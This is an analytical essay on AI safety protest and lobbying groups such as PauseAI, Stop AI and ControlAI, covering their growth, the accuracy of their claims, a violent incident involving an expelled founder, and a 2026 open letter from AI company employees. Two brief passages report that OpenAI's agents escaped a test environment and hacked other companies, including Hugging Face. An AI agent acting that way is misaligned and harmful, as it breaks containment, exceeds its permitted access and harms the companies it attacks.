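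Some of the leaders weren't newcomers. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, who run the American and British branches of the PauseAI movement, both came from the older AI safety and effective altruist communities. Others were new to AI but had campaigned before. Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI, went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in April 2022.

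### Four groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It took its name from the pause letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that March. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026). By October 2023, PauseAI and its partners were planning protests in seven places across six countries (*Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*). According to its undated fundraising plan, PauseAI had more than 2,000 members on its Discord server but only a little over 100 volunteers. By October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report.

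According to the same report, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and reached 681 in the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Many of PauseAI's volunteers therefore joined more than three years after ChatGPT's release, in response to different news, and their quality can't be used to judge the people who joined in 2023.

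Joining takes little effort. PauseAI invites people who can spare anything from five minutes to five days a week, and offers new members a welcome meeting. PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Elmore leads, registered in California in January 2024. It trains local leaders to run events, collect petitions and arrange meetings with members of Congress. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to obey the law and remain non-violent. Organisers check placards before a protest, reject any that show blood, and assign someone to keep the pavement clear.

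Stop AI began in 2024. Elmore says she threw its founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence and practises civil disobedience, though its rules also forbid violence. It seems small. About 20 people came to its press conference in San Francisco in summer 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

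ControlAI lobbies legislators and counts briefings instead of members. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), which covers December 2024 to January 2026, claims that the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians. By March 2026 the total was 279 lawmakers, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

### What insiders feared, and what organisers replied

A memo against "mass movement building" that circulated in 2022 shows that some insiders distrusted recruitment on this scale before PauseAI existed. In the case of campaigning, the worry is that activists simplify the argument, officials come to associate AI safety with exaggeration, and researchers then find it harder to be heard.

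Some campaigners have the same worry about other campaigners. Pull the Plug, a British campaign that launched in early 2026, interrupts industry events. Maxime Fournes, a deep learning engineer who runs PauseAI Global, calls direct action by groups like this "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to turn the public against the movement and give AI companies an excuse to call their opponents criminals.

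Organisers reply that the field neglected public pressure. PauseAI US argues that most Americans have never heard that pausing AI development is possible, so somebody has to demand it. The group would still count strong regulation without a pause as an improvement. Da Rui and Fournes make a related argument to effective altruists, that a social movement would make efforts to govern AI more likely to succeed. Both help run PauseAI, so they would benefit if funders agreed.

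Elmore's argument and the critics' fear are compatible. A large demand can make a moderate one look reasonable and also make everyone associated with it look extreme. Which effect is bigger depends on the audience, and insiders' opinions are a poor guide to that. *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* asked Effective Altruism Forum users to vote on whether protests had helped, harmed or made no difference, but the poll could only measure those users' opinions.

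Some sceptics may have changed their minds after meeting the campaigners. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is by someone who went to a PauseAI conference and found the group's strategy and messages more reasonable than expected. But people who choose to spend several days at a campaign conference are probably easier to persuade than those who stay away.

Even Stop AI has defenders among established researchers. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, testified for its organiser Wynd Kaufmyn at her trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. After she went to jail, David Krueger said she might be remembered as the Rosa Parks of AI risk, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

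Stop AI has been much less friendly to the field. In February 2025, one of its protesters got on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. That April, another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio. Such protests could damage the field's reputation if outsiders can't tell the groups apart. But Stop AI's members openly oppose the community, so it is odd to treat them as weak recruits to it.

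### Are the claims accurate?

*Cheat sheet*, a training page for volunteers who visit American legislators, lists statistics to mention. It comes from a related volunteer network, not from any of the four groups, although it recommends a ControlAI guide to briefing lawmakers. Three of the statistics are correct but support less than a listener might think.

The sheet cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe". He did give that range in a 2023 interview, but it was a personal guess that included catastrophes people cause by misusing AI. The sheet also cites more than 695 scientists and other notable figures who signed the extinction-risk statement. Some of them ran companies that went on building more powerful systems, so signing didn't commit anyone to stopping. The third statistic is that 97% of Americans think AI needs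 rules, but a legislator can't tell from that how many want a pause.

Stop AI's activists believe that AI will probably cause human extinction, which is a stronger claim than figures like these support. Even the top of Amodei's range would put the chance of catastrophe at one in four. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a press release in which Kirchner said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on earth. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that doom was nearly certain long before Stop AI existed, so newcomers didn't introduce the claim that extinction is likely to the field.

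Campaigners also make ordinary mistakes about their own events. PauseAI's press release (2026) correctly said that more than 300 people had marched through London on 28 February, but a later summary on its posts page inflated the number to around 500. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that about 300 people were there at the peak, and that 500 was another organiser's total for the whole day, including a discussion event afterwards.

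### The threat of November 2025 and what followed

In November 2025, according to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money. He had also made statements renouncing non-violence, and the victim feared he might buy a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI blocked his access to the funds, expelled him, and told the police. Its members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility. They were still in contact with him on the evening of 20 November, but the next morning they found his home unlocked and empty.

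Later that morning, someone told the San Francisco police that a man was threatening to harm people at an address near OpenAI's offices. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that OpenAI told its staff to stay inside. Stop AI warned security teams at the main American AI companies and published a statement naming Kirchner. He was still missing in April 2026, and there is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

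Stop AI's leaders took the danger seriously enough to report one of their own founders, but they misjudged their audience. Their statement ended with a message to Kirchner that included the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." An Effective Altruism Forum user thought this was badly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared being attacked.

PauseAI US responded that it had refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal action, and had not worked with Stop AI since its founding. It also disclosed that it had organised a lawful protest with Kirchner in February 2024. Its rules had protected PauseAI, but nobody can expel a person from the whole movement, and the people it expelled started another group. Stop AI in turn says it removed Reichstadter in 2025, yet he joined a march on Anthropic in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI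 That Keeps Improving Itself*.

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

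PauseAI has said that the server gets about 100 messages a day. At that rate, it would have had around 73,000 messages in two years, and he would have posted about one in every 2,000. His case is therefore weak evidence about typical users of the server, and even weaker evidence about typical volunteers. It does show a gap in the rules, because anyone could join the server without signing the agreement that PauseAI US requires of its volunteers.

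Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a long-standing critic of these groups, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says that non-violent campaigning gives frightened people an alternative to violence. All three could be right about different people. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the groups make violence more or less likely, because nobody knows what either man would have done without them.

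Stop AI's lawbreaking has otherwise been peaceful. In February 2025 Kaufmyn and others chained OpenAI's front doors shut and sat in front of them. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reported that a jury convicted her in June 2026. She received a 14-day sentence and expected to serve seven days. This was disciplined conduct by Stop AI's standards, but it would have been grounds for expulsion from PauseAI.

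More serious incidents followed elsewhere in 2026. Someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre, and vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Reports of these attacks don't connect them to PauseAI, Stop AI or ControlAI. Opponents of data centres may have no interest in existential risk, so attributing every attack on the AI industry to AI safety campaigners would exaggerate their part in the violence.

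### Staying power and audiences

Sign-up figures count people who join but not those who leave, so they are weak evidence of persistence. Individual examples are mixed. Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, the group's first full-time employee left after a year but planned to stay on as a volunteer. It would be useful to know what share of the volunteers who join in a given month are still active a year later. The 681 people who signed up in a single week would be a good group to test.

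Protest crowds have grown from a very low base. Miller (2026) reports in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that a year earlier the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. About 300 came in February 2026. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched in March with Stop the AI Race, a campaign led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi. Reports of its next march, on 11 July, range from "over 200" people in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* to about 400 in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), so attendance may have doubled since March or hardly changed.

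Miller's report includes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster. Growing from 300 people to a million would take almost 12 doublings, which would last until about the end of 2032. A LessWrong reader of *One Year of PauseAI UK* objected that AI might surpass top human experts by February 2029. In Miller's scenario, a march that month would draw only about 10,600 people.

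A bigger crowd may also be less united. Marchers in San Francisco complained about rents, job losses and environmental harm as well as extinction. When Miller handed out leaflets in south London in autumn 2026, people mostly wanted to talk about AI weakening children's thinking and making office work sloppy, though young people more often raised the fear that AI would kill everyone. PauseAI has gained allies by marching with groups with these other concerns, but attendance at a joint march doesn't measure how many people accept the argument about existential risk.

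Lobbying is better documented. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Ninety-three of them sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so roughly 7% of the 650 MPs had signed. That is a high yield for cold emails and calls, even if the politicians who agreed to meet were the most receptive. But a politician gives up little by signing and doesn't commit to vote for a law.

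ControlAI also says that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, though parliaments had other reasons to discuss AI. The witnesses in Canada included Krueger, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. If ControlAI did bring about the hearings, its campaigners helped people who had been in the field for years present their arguments to legislators, and didn't replace those arguments with cruder ones.

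Volunteers can get meetings too. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia described approaching politicians from early 2025. The teacher accepted that 50 people with political connections would do far better, but said no such people were making the case in Australia.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatories. It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

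The signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) described the request correctly in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Like activists, Gold (2026) simplified it in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, writing for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

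The main evidence that activists influenced the letter is its timing and its similarity to their demands. Seventeen days before the letter, Trazzi's marchers had demanded that the chief executive of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. The letter's signatories described the same problem, that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Hindustan Times reported that people who work in the AI industry also joined the July march, but that doesn't show that any of them signed the letter.

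But the signatories had more immediate reasons. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook even Altman. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he signed to help establish that automated research might require coordination. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, cited the speed of progress. Neither man mentioned campaigners, although executives might not want to credit people who chant insults outside AI companies' offices.

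Campaigners outside the protest groups did help. Notebookcheck reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and the advocacy group Encode AI, organised the letter. Its wording may have succeeded because it avoided the protesters' language. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the choice of "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", which let people sign without agreeing that development should slow now. Years of calls for a pause may have made "pacing" sound moderate, or "pause" may have become a word that employees wanted to avoid, and the letter's success is consistent with both explanations.

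The organisers could help settle this by publishing dated drafts. If a draft from before the July march contains the main request, the march can't have inspired it, although earlier campaigning could have. The organisers could also ask signatories, preferably in an anonymous survey, when they first supported such a request and what persuaded them.

So far, there is clearer evidence that AI companies and established non-profits have influenced activists than that activists have influenced them. PauseAI took its name and central demand from a letter published by an established non-profit, and its sign-ups jumped after a failure at OpenAI and a resignation at Anthropic. Trazzi's campaign supports its demand by citing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when a journalist asked him about a collective pause in January 2026. Trazzi had gone on hunger strike outside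 DeepMind's London office four months earlier. The protest may have helped prompt the journalist's question, but nobody has shown that it affected Hassabis's answer.
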